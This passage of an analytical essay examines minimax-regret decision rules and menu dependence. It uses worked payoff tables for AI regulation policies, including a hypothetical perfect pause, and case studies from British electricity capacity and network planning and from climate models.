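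An analyst can move the benchmark in one scenario by changing a third option's payoff there. This adds the same number to the regrets of both options being compared, and independence requires that this not change their order. The analyst can repeat this in each scenario, so the order must stay the same when any list of numbers, one per scenario, is added to both sets of regrets. The comparison can therefore depend only on the differences between the two options' regrets.

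Suppose a rule treats regrets of 0 and 10 in two scenarios as being as bad as regrets of 5 and 0. Adding 5 to both regrets in the first scenario shows that it must also treat 5 and 10 as being as bad as 10 and 0. Five points of regret in the first scenario therefore always offset ten in the second, whatever the starting regrets. By continuity, the same rate applies to amounts of every size, so the rule ranks options by a weighted sum of their regrets. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are probabilities, and the weighted sum is expected regret. An option's expected regret is the expected benchmark minus the option's expected payoff. The expected benchmark is the same for every option, so ranking by expected regret is the same as ranking by expected payoff.

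Minimax regret has no fixed rate of exchange, because only an option's worst scenario counts towards its score.

The theorem applies only to rules that work from regrets. Maximin satisfies independence without probabilities because it uses the payoffs directly. Somebody who wants independence must therefore either give up regrets or assign probabilities. Stoye (2011) uses this connection in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, where he treats failures of independence as the behavioural sign of ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that a person does not reduce to a single set of probabilities.

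### Choices that go in a circle

Because the order of two options depends on the menu, comparisons of two options at a time may not fit together. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three options in which minimax regret prefers y to x when only those two are available, z to y, and x to z. These simple payoffs produce the same cycle:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
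| x | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| y | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| z | 10 | 20 | 0 |

With only x and y on the menu, x falls 20 points short in scenario A, while y falls 10 short in B and in C, so the rule selects y. In each of the other two pairs, the losing option likewise trails by 20 points in one scenario, and the winning option trails by 10 in the other two. With all three options on the menu, the benchmark in every scenario is 20 and every option has a maximum regret of 20, so the rule ranks them equally.

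This matters to an agency that narrows its options in stages, because in such a cycle the option left out of the first comparison wins. If the agency compares x with y and then compares the winner with z, it chooses z. If it starts with y and z, it chooses x, and if it starts with x and z, it chooses y. The three realistic AI policies don't form such a cycle, since licensing beats each of the others in a direct comparison and light regulation beats slowdown. But an agency can't assume this without checking, and it can avoid the problem by calculating regrets once for all feasible options.

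### The independence that minimax regret keeps

Theorists have also looked for a set of axioms that only minimax regret satisfies. Halpern and Leung credit Hayashi and Stoye with finding such axioms for a more general rule, which minimises the worst expected regret over a set of probabilities. Plain minimax regret is the special case in which the set contains every possible probability. Because these rules violate full independence, their sets of axioms need a weaker axiom in its place.

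Stoye's axiom, *independence of never strictly optimal alternatives*, requires that adding a never strictly optimal option leave the order of the existing options unchanged. An option is never strictly optimal if, in every scenario, something already on the menu does at least as well. Minimax regret satisfies the axiom because adding such an option doesn't raise the best available outcome in any scenario, so the regret of every existing option stays the same.

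Halpern and Leung's comparison of the axioms also shows what minimax regret gains by giving up full independence. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the government's chosen policy takes effect or some fixed third policy replaces it. It seems the toss shouldn't change which policy the government prefers, since its choice matters only if the chosen policy takes effect. Minimax regret meets this requirement as long as the coin toss applies to every policy on the menu, because the toss then halves every regret.

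Maximin can reverse its ranking of two policies when a coin toss might replace the government's choice with a third. In the first table of payoffs, licensing was worth 30 if AI is hard to control and 60 if it is easy, while voluntary standards were worth 10 and 90. Maximin prefers licensing because its worst payoff is higher. Now suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the government's choice is replaced by a policy worth 100 if AI is hard to control and 0 if it is easy. Before the toss, licensing has average payoffs of 65 and 30, and voluntary standards have 55 and 45. The worst of these are 30 and 45, so maximin switches to voluntary standards. Options that the government could have chosen but didn't have no effect on maximin's ranking. Neither kind of added policy changes a ranking by expected payoff, but that ranking requires probabilities for the scenarios.

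A dominated option is never strictly optimal, so adding one doesn't change the other options' regrets or how minimax regret ranks them. Adding such an option often does change what people choose. Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, recount an experiment in which researchers offered people 6 dollars or a good pen. Of 106 people, 36 per cent took the pen. When the researchers added an unattractive second pen, 46 per cent of another 115 people took the good pen and 2 per cent took the bad one. The bad pen was a *decoy*, an option that makes a better one look more appealing. Minimax regret can't explain this pattern because the bad pen is never the best choice.

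Gulko and Leung propose *maximin safety*, a rule that measures each option's margin over the worst option in each scenario and selects the option whose smallest margin is largest. It satisfies a mirror image of Stoye's axiom, in which adding an option that is never strictly the worst does not change how the existing options rank. Adding a perfect policy therefore leaves their ranking unchanged, but adding a sufficiently bad one can change it.

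On the realistic AI menu, the smallest margins over the worst option in each scenario are 20 for licensing and 0 for both light regulation and slowdown, so licensing ranks first. Adding a useless policy worth 20 in every scenario leaves the smallest margins for licensing and light regulation unchanged. But slowdown is no longer the worst option in M or S, so its smallest margin rises to 25 and it ranks first, even though the added policy is worse than slowdown in every scenario. Measuring from the worst option instead of the best would therefore protect a ranking from idealised policies, but adding a bad policy could still change it.

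*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, from July 2026, is the most recent extension of Stoye's work. It keeps his axiom unchanged and deals with a different weakness of minimax regret, which is that people who choose a plan before they see the data may not want to follow it afterwards. In one example, coin tosses assign patients to two treatments. By chance, 1,000 patients receive treatment A and 55 per cent of them do well, while 100 receive treatment B and 99 per cent do well. Hardly anyone who saw these results would recommend treatment A, but the minimax-regret plan for this kind of trial still does. It multiplies the number of patients in each group by how far the group's success rate exceeds one half, which gives 50 for A and 49 for B.

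The paper proposes a criterion that the decision maker will still want to follow after seeing the data. It requires probabilities for the possible data but not for the underlying states of the world. Once the data are in, the decision maker minimises the worst expected regret over a set of beliefs about those states. To characterise this criterion, the paper adopts Stoye's axiom on never strictly optimal alternatives and adds full independence only for options whose payoffs depend on the data and not on the underlying state. Independence therefore holds only where the decision maker has probabilities, as Anderson and Zachary's theorem would lead one to expect.

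The new criterion alone does not prevent an infeasible ideal from changing a ranking. If a government has no informative data about which of the three AI scenarios it is in, and admits every belief about them, the criterion reduces to ordinary minimax regret. Adding the perfect pause would then reorder the realistic policies as before.

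## Is it irrational to let an unavailable option matter?

Adding a third policy to the menu can reasonably change how two others rank, but only if the third is feasible or its presence gives the decision-maker new information. An idealised option that exists only in an analyst's model meets neither condition. The best-known defences of menu-dependent choice either fail for such an option or support removing it from the menu.

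### Chernoff's objection and Savage's reply

In 1954, Chernoff objected that minimax regret can let a rejected option affect the choice among the others. The rule may select the third of four strategies, then switch to the second when the fourth becomes unavailable. He thought an undesirable strategy should have no such influence. In the worked AI example, minimax regret rejects the costlier pause, but including it still determines which other policy is selected.

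The objection is based on the idea that a comparison of two policies should depend only on those two. Licensing is worth 30 points in H because of what a permit system would do to AI developers, and slowdown is worth 40 because of what a slowdown would do. Imagining a perfect pause changes neither number. If the payoffs already include everything that matters about the results, a third policy is irrelevant to the comparison.

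Savage agreed that it would be absurd to call one act the best on a short list and then, after more acts are added, call a different act from the short list the best. But nobody he knew claimed that minimax regret finds the best act. He saw it as a rule of thumb for people who cannot say which act is best because they have no probabilities they trust. He also thought that anyone who puts all acts in a single order and obeys his sure-thing principle has practically adopted probabilities. Under that principle, roughly, scenarios in which two acts have the same result should not affect the choice between them. Maximin gives a single order but violates the principle.

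Stoye links failures of independence to ambiguity, which explains why someone without probabilities might violate independence but doesn't justify every violation. Adding a perfect pause to a table doesn't change how unsure a government is about whether alignment is hard. Yet two governments with the same doubts and powers could rank licensing and slowdown differently because one government's analyst had listed the pause.

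Manski complains in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (2008) that Chernoff relied on his own intuition and never argued that minimax regret leads to worse results. The usual argument that inconsistent choices cause harm is the money pump. If the rule ranks y above x, z above y and x above z, as in the circular example, a trader could charge someone who holds x and follows the rule a penny for each swap until they hold x again.

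Manski replies that the story works only if the victim has no memory and no foresight. Anyone who sees the three trades coming should treat them as one decision, and ending up with x and three pennies fewer is worse than keeping x. The reply seems right for a government that considers all its options in a single decision, but weaker for an agency that narrows its options in stages without looking ahead.

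### When a menu carries news

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, say that someone who sees only another person's choices would probably look first for a single ordering that explains them. The economist Amartya Sen denies that failing to find one shows a fault. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argues that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

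In some of the most persuasive examples, the added option conveys information. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) retells one from the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A restaurant customer offered steak or fish orders fish, because a mediocre kitchen might ruin a steak. The waiter then mentions that frog's legs and fried snails are also available. The customer knows that only good restaurants serve those, and so orders steak. In an example of Sen's, a woman accepts a new acquaintance's invitation to coffee, but goes home when he adds that they could smoke marijuana instead, because she has learned something about him from the offer.

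An online discussion, *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?*, includes a mathematical example. One bet pays £10 if 1 + 1 = 2. Another pays £30 if the smallest prime factor of 1,019,489 ends in 1, which seems to have a chance of slightly under a quarter, so the £10 bet is better. Then a third bet is added, which pays £20 if 1,019,489 = 71 × 83 × 173. That equation is easy to check and true, so the smallest prime factor is 71 and the £30 bet becomes the best of the three. A commenter replies that independence still holds once the person has absorbed this information, because they would now take the £30 bet even if offered only the first two.

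This reply suggests a test for AI policies. If an added option changed the choice by providing information, the new choice should stay the same after the option is removed. The customer who hears that the frog's legs have run out still wants steak. But a government that moved from licensing to slowdown because of a perfect pause learned nothing from that option, since the analyst made it up. The government will go back to licensing once the analyst removes the pause and recalculates.

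In other circumstances, the listing of a pause could give an analyst new information. Suppose diplomats propose one because rival governments have privately said they would accept inspections. Foreign developers might then be more likely to match a domestic slowdown, and the analyst might raise slowdown's payoff in H from 40 to 55. On the realistic menu, the maximum regrets would become 25 for licensing and 45 each for slowdown and light regulation. Slowdown would do better than before but still rank behind licensing. Once the analyst has included the new information in the payoffs, the perfect pause no longer needs to be in the table.

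### When the alternatives change what a choice means

Sen also gives examples in which the chooser learns nothing from the menu. A guest passes over the only apple in a fruit tray and takes a pear, since it is rude to take the last fruit of its kind. With two apples in the tray, the same guest would take an apple. Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish such cases, where the standard of judgment refers to the menu, from cases where the chooser learns something from it. They also show how to restore consistency by describing the choices more fully. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, and the guest has a reason to care about the difference.

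Turning down a real offer can be a different act from never receiving one. If other states offer a pause agreement and a government chooses licensing instead, they may see this as a refusal and speed up their own programmes. That response is a result of choosing licensing, so it belongs in licensing's payoffs. But a government cannot refuse an agreement that nobody can offer, so adding an imaginary pause to the decision table does not change what happens if the government chooses licensing.

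Another of Luce and Raiffa's examples is closer to regret. An arbitrator divides a benefit between two parties and considers how far each falls short of the most it could have received. Suppose there are 100 points to divide and either party could get them all. An even split leaves each party 50 short. If instead the first party can receive at most 50, an even split gives it everything it could have had, while the second party is still 50 short. An arbitrator who wants equal shortfalls will then give the first party 25 points and the second 75, so that each is 25 short.

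A defender of minimax regret can reasonably cite the arbitrator, who is not obviously irrational. But the arbitrator measures disappointment against outcomes that were possible. If the first party could never have received more than 50 points, entering 100 as its maximum would make the arbitrator compensate it for missing points it could not have had. Including a perfect pause in the AI table likewise counts regret for missing an outcome that was never possible.

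Savage thought menu dependence was most natural in groups. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might hear that goose is also available and compromise on duck. Under his group version of the rule, adding the perfect pause would likewise move a committee from licensing to slowdown if each scenario had one member who was certain of it. If the committee then learned that the pause was impossible, it should return to licensing, because the reason for the compromise would be gone.

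Fear of blame could be another reason to include the ideal option. After a disaster, critics may compare what the government did with a perfect pause, even if no such pause was possible. If officials expect this blame to harm something they care about, they can subtract that harm from the payoffs of the policies that would attract the blame. They would then have to say how large the harm is and whether it should count in a decision about public safety.

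### Manski's defence covers only the real menu

Manski's own defence goes further than Sen's because it does not need a separate explanation for each menu. He proposes a principle called respect for actuality, under which advice should promote welfare in the choice problem the decision maker actually faces. A farmer deciding what to plant wants a good profit from the crops available, and need not care whether the choice is consistent with choices from other lists of crops. Manski returned to the subject in *Actualist rationality* (2011).

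He shows that apparently inconsistent choices can be sensible. In his example, a farmer has three identical fields and faces one of two kinds of season. In the first kind, a field of corn earns 2 and a field of soy loses 1, and in the second these payoffs are reversed. A fallow field earns nothing. The first field can take corn or soy, the second soy or fallow, and the third corn or fallow. Minimax regret permits corn in the first field, soy in the second and fallow in the third, so the farmer seems to prefer corn to soy, soy to fallow and fallow to corn. But the farmer is diversifying, because this plan earns 1 in either season, while every plan that avoids such a cycle earns nothing or makes a loss in one of them.

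Manski holds that, without probabilities, the only advice everyone should accept is to avoid dominated options. He considers minimax regret one of several reasonable ways to choose among the rest. He accepts that it builds its benchmarks from the payoffs of different options, because all of those options are in the actual choice set.

That condition excludes idealised options. Manski says the farmer's advice should not refer to profits from a different menu of crops. A benchmark of 90 in H refers to a different menu, one on which the government can stop AI training everywhere. Under his principle, slowdown's real 40 points can therefore affect how licensing compares with light regulation, but the perfect pause cannot affect anything. The principle also rules out removing the pause as an option while keeping its score as the benchmark. An analyst who defends minimax regret on Manski's grounds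 has to calculate regrets from the feasible options alone.

Manski's basic argument assumes that the decision maker knows its choice set, but a government may not. He also considers people who will face one of several menus and must commit in advance to a choice from each, and he treats the menu as part of the scenario. A government could likewise plan for two cases, one in which the perfect pause is achievable and one in which it is not, and measure regret in each against the options available in that case.

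A plan to pause where possible and otherwise adopt licensing has a maximum regret of 40, which comes from pausing in M. With light regulation as the fallback, the maximum is also 40. With slowdown, it is 45, because of slowdown's regret in M when no pause is available. Slowdown is therefore the worst of the three fallbacks, although it ranks first among the realistic policies when the analyst treats the pause as certainly available.

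### Comparing real policies with perfect ones

Economists debated a related use of ideals in the 1950s and 1960s. In a 1969 essay quoted by Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), Harold Demsetz criticised colleagues who compared existing institutions with an ideal, found a gap, and concluded that the institutions were inefficient. He called this the nirvana approach and recommended comparing real institutions with each other. He thought the nirvana approach encouraged several mistakes, including the "people could be different" fallacy. One could make the same criticism of a perfect pause whose payoff is calculated on the assumption that no company or government will cheat.

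Demsetz did allow one use for an ideal. An analyst may measure how far each practical alternative diverges from it and choose the one that seems most likely to minimise the divergence. This doesn't permit putting the perfect pause in the benchmark row, although it may seem to.

If the government knew that alignment was hard, it would rank its policies in the same order whether it measured them against 90 or 40. Under Demsetz's wording, the pause doesn't matter even when the government is uncertain. Light regulation diverges least from the benchmark in M and S, and slowdown diverges least in H, whether or not the benchmark includes the pause. Choosing the policy most likely to diverge least therefore requires probabilities, but only to judge whether H is more probable than M and S together.

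A more intuitive argument for slowdown is that it is the closest feasible policy to a perfect pause. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's 1956 theory of the second best shows why this is a poor reason. They proved that if one condition for an ideal result cannot be met, meeting all the others is generally no longer best. Suppose a monopoly produces too little of some good, and its factory also pollutes. If the government cannot control the pollution, breaking up the monopoly fixes one problem but may make matters worse overall, because pollution rises with output.

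The theorem comes from the economics of taxes and tariffs, but *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2020) extends its mathematical model to moral and political ideals. It is relevant to AI pauses because a domestic slowdown reproduces part of a perfect pause in one country, but without the foreign compliance that made the pause valuable. The slowdown has the lowest payoff of the three realistic policies in M and S, and it could have the lowest payoff in H too if it handed the lead to less careful developers abroad.

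The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks whether Lipsey and Lancaster proved that we shouldn't get as close to an ideal as we can. The answer depends on whether "close" means similar in features or similar in payoff. An option can share most of an ideal's features and still be much worse than one that shares few of them. But in a known scenario, the option closest to the ideal in payoff is always the best one available. Regret measures closeness in payoff, so the theorem does not refute minimax regret. It refutes only the idea that slowdown deserves first place because it resembles the pause.

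Sen argued more broadly in his 2009 book *The Idea of Justice* that people can judge one imperfect social arrangement to be more just than another without agreeing on what a perfectly just society would look like. In the same way, knowing that Everest is the highest mountain in the world does not help anyone decide whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley. If he is right, a government doesn't need to settle what a perfect pause would achieve before it compares licensing with slowdown.

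### What an ideal is still good for

The best argument for keeping an ideal in view is that a low maximum regret can be too reassuring. On the realistic menu, licensing has a maximum regret of only 15, but it still yields just 30 points if alignment is hard. Its regret is low because no other available policy would do much better. Someone who saw only the regrets could miss how badly every available policy does in H, but comparing them with the perfect pause makes this obvious.

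Including the pause also lets us estimate roughly how much is lost without international cooperation. In H, the best realistic policy yields 40 points and the pause would yield 90, so cooperation would add 50 points. It would add nothing in M or S. If H had a 20 per cent probability, and the government could find out which scenario it was in before acting, being able to carry out a perfect pause would add 10 points on average. That figure could help a government decide how much to spend on diplomacy or on ways to verify that AI training has stopped.

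Treating an ideal as a target can also suggest feasible options that nobody had listed. For example, a government can now combine licensing with a programme to develop inspection methods. If the programme makes a later agreement more likely, the analyst can include that benefit in that option's payoffs. This is compatible with Manski's principle, which allows a decision maker to consider future choices that today's decision may affect.

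None of these uses requires including the ideal in the ranking. An analyst can calculate regrets from the feasible options alone and report the gaps between the realistic policies and the perfect pause in a separate column. Philosophers disagree about what makes a policy feasible, but that dispute concerns which options belong on the menu.

Whichever realistic policy the government chooses, it loses the extra 50 points that a perfect pause would bring in H. Its choice can change the payoff by at most 30 points in H, compared with 45 in M. A supporter of slowdown might still want the pause in the ranking to show how much is at stake if alignment is hard, but they can give H more weight by saying how likely it is. Slowdown beats licensing by 10 points in H and trails it by 30 in M and 20 in S. If M and S are equally likely, slowdown has the highest expected payoff of the three policies when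 the probability of H is above about 71 per cent. A government that thinks H is that likely can defend slowdown without mentioning a perfect pause.

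## What happened when public planners used the rule?

British electricity planners have used minimax regret, which they call least worst regret, to decide how much generating capacity to buy and which transmission lines to build. Most of the criticism was that the rule gives an unlikely scenario as much weight as a likely one. Advisers also warned that an unrealistic option could settle the choice between two realistic ones. They argued this from theory and invented figures, and did not identify a real decision that had gone wrong this way. Consultants recommended replacing the rule in February 2025, and the network planning method that the energy regulator approved in April 2026 does not use it.

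### Buying generating capacity

In 2014 the British government was preparing its first capacity auction, which would pay power stations and other suppliers to be available in the winter of 2018–19. National Grid, which operated the transmission system, had to recommend how much capacity to buy. It modelled 31 cases with different assumptions about the economy, weather, power station failures and imports, and each case produced its own figure. The government's Electricity Market Reform Panel of Technical Experts suggested using least worst regret to choose one, according to its *Final Report on National Grid's Electricity Capacity Report* (2014). National Grid raised the idea at industry workshops and then adopted it.

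The panel agreed that putting probabilities on the broad scenarios was difficult. But it saw no reason to treat every variation on them as equally likely, and suggested giving outlying cases a weight of perhaps 5 per cent, against 100 per cent for the central ones. It also noted that National Grid had a potential conflict of interest, because the public would blame it for blackouts while consumers would pay for any excess capacity.

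The government decided to buy 53.3 gigawatts (GW), the top of the range that National Grid had recommended. Newbery, who had served on the panel, and Grubb argued in *The Final Hurdle* (2014) that this was probably too much. One of their main objections was that National Grid had assumed that cables from neighbouring countries would make no net contribution when supplies were tight. Most of the 31 cases shared that assumption, so a different decision rule would have done little to correct it.

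*Methods for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Kvekvetsia, 2016) reproduces National Grid's simplified figures for a later auction, for the winter of 2017–18. The cost of each target combines the price of the capacity with the estimated cost of shortages, so the benchmark is the lowest cost in each scenario. The table gives regrets in millions of pounds.

| | 51.0 GW | 52.8 GW | 53.8 GW | 55.6 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
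| Warm winter | 0 | 40 | 82 | 167 |
| Base case | 83 | 0 | 13 | 79 |
| Cold winter | 245 | 22 | 0 | 34 |
| 2.8 GW of contracted capacity fails to appear | 1,075 | 262 | 83 | 0 |
| Maximum regret | 1,075 | 262 | 83 | 167 |

National Grid chose 53.8 GW. Kvekvetsia, a consultant at NERA, checked this target against expected costs, assuming that the first three scenarios were equally likely. The 53.8 GW target has the lowest expected cost if the chance of the missing capacity is between roughly 6 and 42 per cent. This range is wide, so in this case the rule's choice was sensible under many reasonable beliefs about that chance.

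An idealised option could still have changed the purchase, although nobody proposed one. If an analyst had added a target of 52.8 GW under contracts that no supplier ever breaks, it would have cost £2,651 million in the missing-capacity scenario, the same as 52.8 GW in the base case. The cheapest real target in that scenario, 55.6 GW, costs £2,788 million. The benchmark would therefore fall by £137 million, raising the regret of 53.8 GW in that scenario from £83 million to £220 million. The regret of 55.6 GW would rise from zero to £137 million, but its maximum regret would still be £167 million, in the warm-winter scenario. Among the real targets, the rule would now select 55.6 GW instead of 53.8 GW. Buying the extra 1.8 GW would cost £85 million more if the winter turned out warm.

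### Network projects and the dispute over probabilities

National Grid also used the rule to recommend transmission projects in its Network Options Assessment. Its *Network Options Assessment Report Methodology* (2015) described the method for the first assessment, due by the end of March 2016. Building a line costs money, but without it the operator may have to pay some generators to produce less and others to produce more because the existing lines are full. Which cost is larger depends on where people build wind farms and how much electricity they use, and the planners had several scenarios for both.

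In a December 2015 letter that Kvekvetsia quotes, the energy regulator Ofgem called the Gone Green scenario increasingly over-optimistic and warned that combining it with least worst regret could lead to inefficient plans. National Grid, then the system operator, recognised the concern that its method might recommend building lines too early, or lines that would be underused. But it defended the method as fit for purpose with some improvements, in a report now published by its successor, the National Energy System Operator (NESO).

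In its *Final Report on National Grid's Electricity Capacity Report* (2016), the EMR Panel of Technical Experts measured how much the missing probabilities mattered for generating capacity. National Grid had calculated a target of 49.5 GW for 2020–21. Its calculation included cases in which contracted capacity failed to appear, in steps of 0.4 GW up to a worst case of 2.3 GW. The panel gave these cases less weight, with the lowest weight on the smallest loss. A weight of 50 per cent on the worst case lowered the target by 0.6 GW, and 33 per cent lowered it by 0.9 GW. At 15 per cent, the target fell by 1.4 GW, the same as if the panel had left all these cases out. At the £49 per kilowatt per year that the calculation assumed for new capacity, 1.4 GW costs about £69 million a year.

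National Grid replied that such weights would be arbitrary. In separate work on reserves for 2016–17, it had included the closure of up to 2.8 GW of coal plant and refused to give this a low probability. Two coal stations announced their closure shortly afterwards. The announcements are weaker evidence for that refusal than National Grid thought, since an event with a one-in-three chance should happen a third of the time. The academics who advised National Grid found a smaller effect for the broad scenarios, where using a range of probabilities moved the target by about 0.4 GW in either direction. The panel recommended considering a wholly probabilistic method, but saw some merit in a rule that required no judgement about the relative likelihood of scenarios that had survived long consultation.

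For network projects, the operator tested a compromise called least worst weighted regret in 2020–21 with the University of Melbourne. An analyst multiplies the regrets in each scenario by that scenario's weight, then selects the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. The operator kept this approach in the following year's methodology (hosted by NESO) to help a committee discuss marginal projects. The approach still judges each option by only one scenario, so the weights are not probabilities. Adding an option can also still change the ranking of the existing ones.

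### When a rejected option decides the choice

Kvekvetsia gave planners a simple example of this problem in 2016. A planner can make a small, medium or large investment, costing 10, 20 or 30 to build. Larger investments have lower running costs, so they do better when demand is high. The total costs are:

| | Low demand | Medium demand | High demand | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small investment | 24 | 66 | 94 | 58 |
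| Medium investment | 24 | 36 | 44 | 8 |
| Large investment | 31 | 34 | 36 | 7 |

The large investment initially ranks first under the rule. Then the running cost of the small investment falls from 14 to 11 per unit of demand, so its total costs become 21, 54 and 76. It is still by far the worst of the three, with a maximum regret of 40. But at 21 it is now the cheapest option when demand is low, which raises the large investment's regret there from 7 to 10. The medium investment's regret there rises only from 0 to 3, so its maximum regret stays at 8 and it now ranks first.

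This violates the ranking form of independence because neither the medium nor the large investment has changed. If demand has an 80 per cent chance of being medium and a 10 per cent chance of each extreme, the large investment has the lowest expected cost both before and after.

Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025), of the University of Edinburgh, put this objection to NESO in *CSNP*. (CSNP stands for Centralised Strategic Network Plan, NESO's new long-term plan for energy networks.) They wrote that the preference between two decisions may depend on a third, even when that third decision is "not itself sensible". They added that one can generally make any decision win by introducing another with carefully chosen costs, and that interested parties could exploit this.

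That goes further than the theorem they cite from Anderson and Zachary, which guarantees this only for an option that is already strictly the best in some scenario. If a planner has 32 packages and four scenarios, at most four packages can meet this condition, since each scenario can have only one strictly best option. The theorem gives no guarantee for the remaining packages, of which there are at least 28.

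Gaming a network plan would also be harder than the theorem implies. A developer submits a single project and can't choose the costs of a complete package. If there are already five projects, a sixth doubles the number of packages from 32 to 64, and the operator uses its model to calculate the cost of running the network with each. The developer could still exaggerate what the project would achieve or how soon it could be ready. Dent and colleagues give no example of anyone doing so.

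### The 2025 review

NESO commissioned a review because it was changing how it planned. It had compared projects across several scenarios, but was moving to a single government-backed pathway for the nearer term, with a range of pathways only for the longer term. NESO thought least worst regret might not suit this approach, or the need to build lines ahead of demand.

Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), in *CSNP*, tested least worst regret on figures representative of a past network assessment. The planner could build any combination of five projects, A to E, which gave 32 packages, including building nothing. They calculated the cost of each package in four scenarios. The rule selected all five projects, with a maximum regret of £1.5 million.

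They then raised the cost of the original winner, building all five, by £10 million in one scenario, an increase of 0.04 per cent. The rule now selected A, B, C and E, leaving out D. This tested the rule's sensitivity to a cost rather than to the menu, because the same 32 packages were available both times. A planner using expected costs might reasonably change the choice too.

The change of winner also mattered little financially. If £10 million is a 0.04 per cent increase, the total cost is about £25 billion. In the reviewers' calculations for the altered case, the highest expected regret was about £8 million for the new winner and £10 million for the old one, so a planner who picked either would be within a small fraction of 1 per cent of the best result. Planners who see only which option the rule selects may not know how close the options were.

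The reviewers recommended *robust Bayesian analysis* instead. It begins with the same costs, then proceeds as follows:

1. The analyst gives each scenario a probability and calculates the expected cost of every package.
2. The analyst repeats this for many different sets of probabilities and records which package is cheapest each time.
3. The analyst looks at the probabilities for which the usual winner loses, and at how much it loses by.
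4. If the planners can rule out some of those probabilities, the analyst narrows the range and runs the calculation again.

With the original costs, building all five projects was cheapest in 99.4 per cent of the probability space, the full range of probabilities that the reviewers tried. Building only A, B and C was cheapest in nearly all the rest. With the altered costs, the package without D was cheapest in 57 per cent of the space, and all five projects in most of the remainder. The preferred package changed under the new method, as it had under least worst regret, but the planner could see from the fall in the leading package's share, from 99.4 to 57 per cent, that the choice had become close. If the planners thought the scenario with the altered cost was at least 40 per cent likely, the share for the package without D rose to 84 per cent.

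Palmer and colleagues label these shares "confidence", which is easy to misunderstand. A share of 99.4 per cent means that the package wins for almost all the sets of probabilities tried, including sets that nobody believes. It does not mean that the package has a 99.4 per cent chance of being the best.

The shares also depend on which options are compared. Adding an option can reduce one package's share of the probability space much more than another's, which can reverse their ranking. In the simple AI example with two scenarios, voluntary standards have a higher expected payoff than licensing whenever the probability that AI is hard to control is below 0.6, so their share is 60 per cent and licensing's is 40 per cent.

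Suppose another policy is available, worth 3 if AI is hard to control and 93 if it is easy, compared with 10 and 90 for voluntary standards. The new policy does best whenever the probability of the hard scenario is below 0.3. Voluntary standards now do best only between 0.3 and 0.6, or 30 per cent of the range, while licensing keeps its 40 per cent. An analyst who ranks options by the share of the range in which they do best would now put licensing ahead of voluntary standards. The same could happen in a network plan if several similar packages split the range that favours them. Comparing two options at a time avoids this, because voluntary standards still beat licensing in 60 per cent of the range.

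The review that recommended replacing least worst regret still placed it second of four methods, ahead of stochastic optimisation and info-gap decision theory, which looks for plans that can tolerate large errors in the estimates. The reviewers scored each method from 1 to 5 on 16 criteria, with weights based on a workshop and seven survey responses from NESO. Ease of explanation had a weight of 19 per cent and management of uncertainty 9 per cent. No criterion covered whether an irrelevant option could change the answer. The second place is therefore evidence that the rule is practical for a planning office, but little evidence of whether its rankings are reliable.

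### What the new network plan uses

NESO did not include the recommended method in its procedure for choosing a network. The electricity appraisal chapter of NESO's *Centralised Strategic Network Plan Methodology* (2026) relies on cost-benefit analysis under one chosen energy pathway. None of the steps in the chapter calculates regret or tests different sets of probabilities.

The planners first discard projects that are infeasible or offer less benefit than a comparable project. They combine the rest into complete network designs and keep those with the highest net present value (discounted benefits minus discounted costs). They then rank these designs separately for their effects on the environment and on communities, and for how easy they would be to build and operate. Finally, they run a cost-benefit analysis on the designs that do well on all four criteria and consider the results together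 with effects they cannot express in money.

Using a single pathway removes the form of menu dependence that affects minimax regret, because raising the only benchmark adds the same regret to every option. But the planners lose the comparison across scenarios, which was the reason for using regret. They may test the chosen design against other pathways and vary costs or delivery dates, but these tests come after or alongside a selection based on one pathway.

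The shortlist can still depend on which designs are considered. In NESO's illustration, a design must rank in the top five on each of the four criteria. Suppose a design ranks fifth on environmental impact and passes the other tests. If someone adds a design that is excellent for the environment but almost impossible to build, the first design drops to sixth and fails, even though the added design fails too. NESO can widen the limit, for example to the top seven, and its early feasibility check should remove the least realistic designs. That check therefore matters even though the planners have stopped using regret.

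Ofgem (2026) approved the methodology on 15 April, on condition that NESO supply more detail. NESO must submit a framework for sensitivity testing by the end of 2027, and may not start the testing until Ofgem approves the framework. Ofgem has therefore approved cost-benefit analysis on one pathway, but not yet the tests of how much the result depends on its assumptions. NESO's *Centralised Strategic Network Plan (CSNP) Methodology appendices* (2026) give the end of 2028 as the expected date of the final plan, so nobody can yet compare its choices with those that least worst regret would have produced.

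### Climate policy and the global planner

Climate researchers have also used minimax regret, usually with computer models that combine the economy and the climate. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, describes its use for decisions about emissions cuts and investment in agricultural research. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (July 2026) applies the rule to 100 models, formed by combining five projections of population and economic growth, two climate models, two sets of assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions, and five estimates of the damage from warming.

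For each of the 100 models, the researchers calculated the path of global emissions cuts from 2020 to 2300 that would produce the most welfare if that model were correct. These 100 paths are the options, and the 100 models are the scenarios, which the researchers call states of the world. They tested all 10,000 combinations of path and scenario. The benchmark in each scenario is the welfare from the path calculated for that scenario.

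The path with the smallest maximum regret cuts net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050 and then removes carbon dioxide from the air. About 80 per cent of the candidate paths reach zero later. Under the selected path, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the scenarios and never exceeds 2.6°C, while some other combinations of path and scenario reach 5°C. The rule favours fast cuts because emitting too much causes far more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the optimum causes about four times as much regret, on average, as emitting the same amount less than the optimum, and about fifteen times as much when the worst cases are compared. The largest regrets occur in models where warming permanently slows economic growth.

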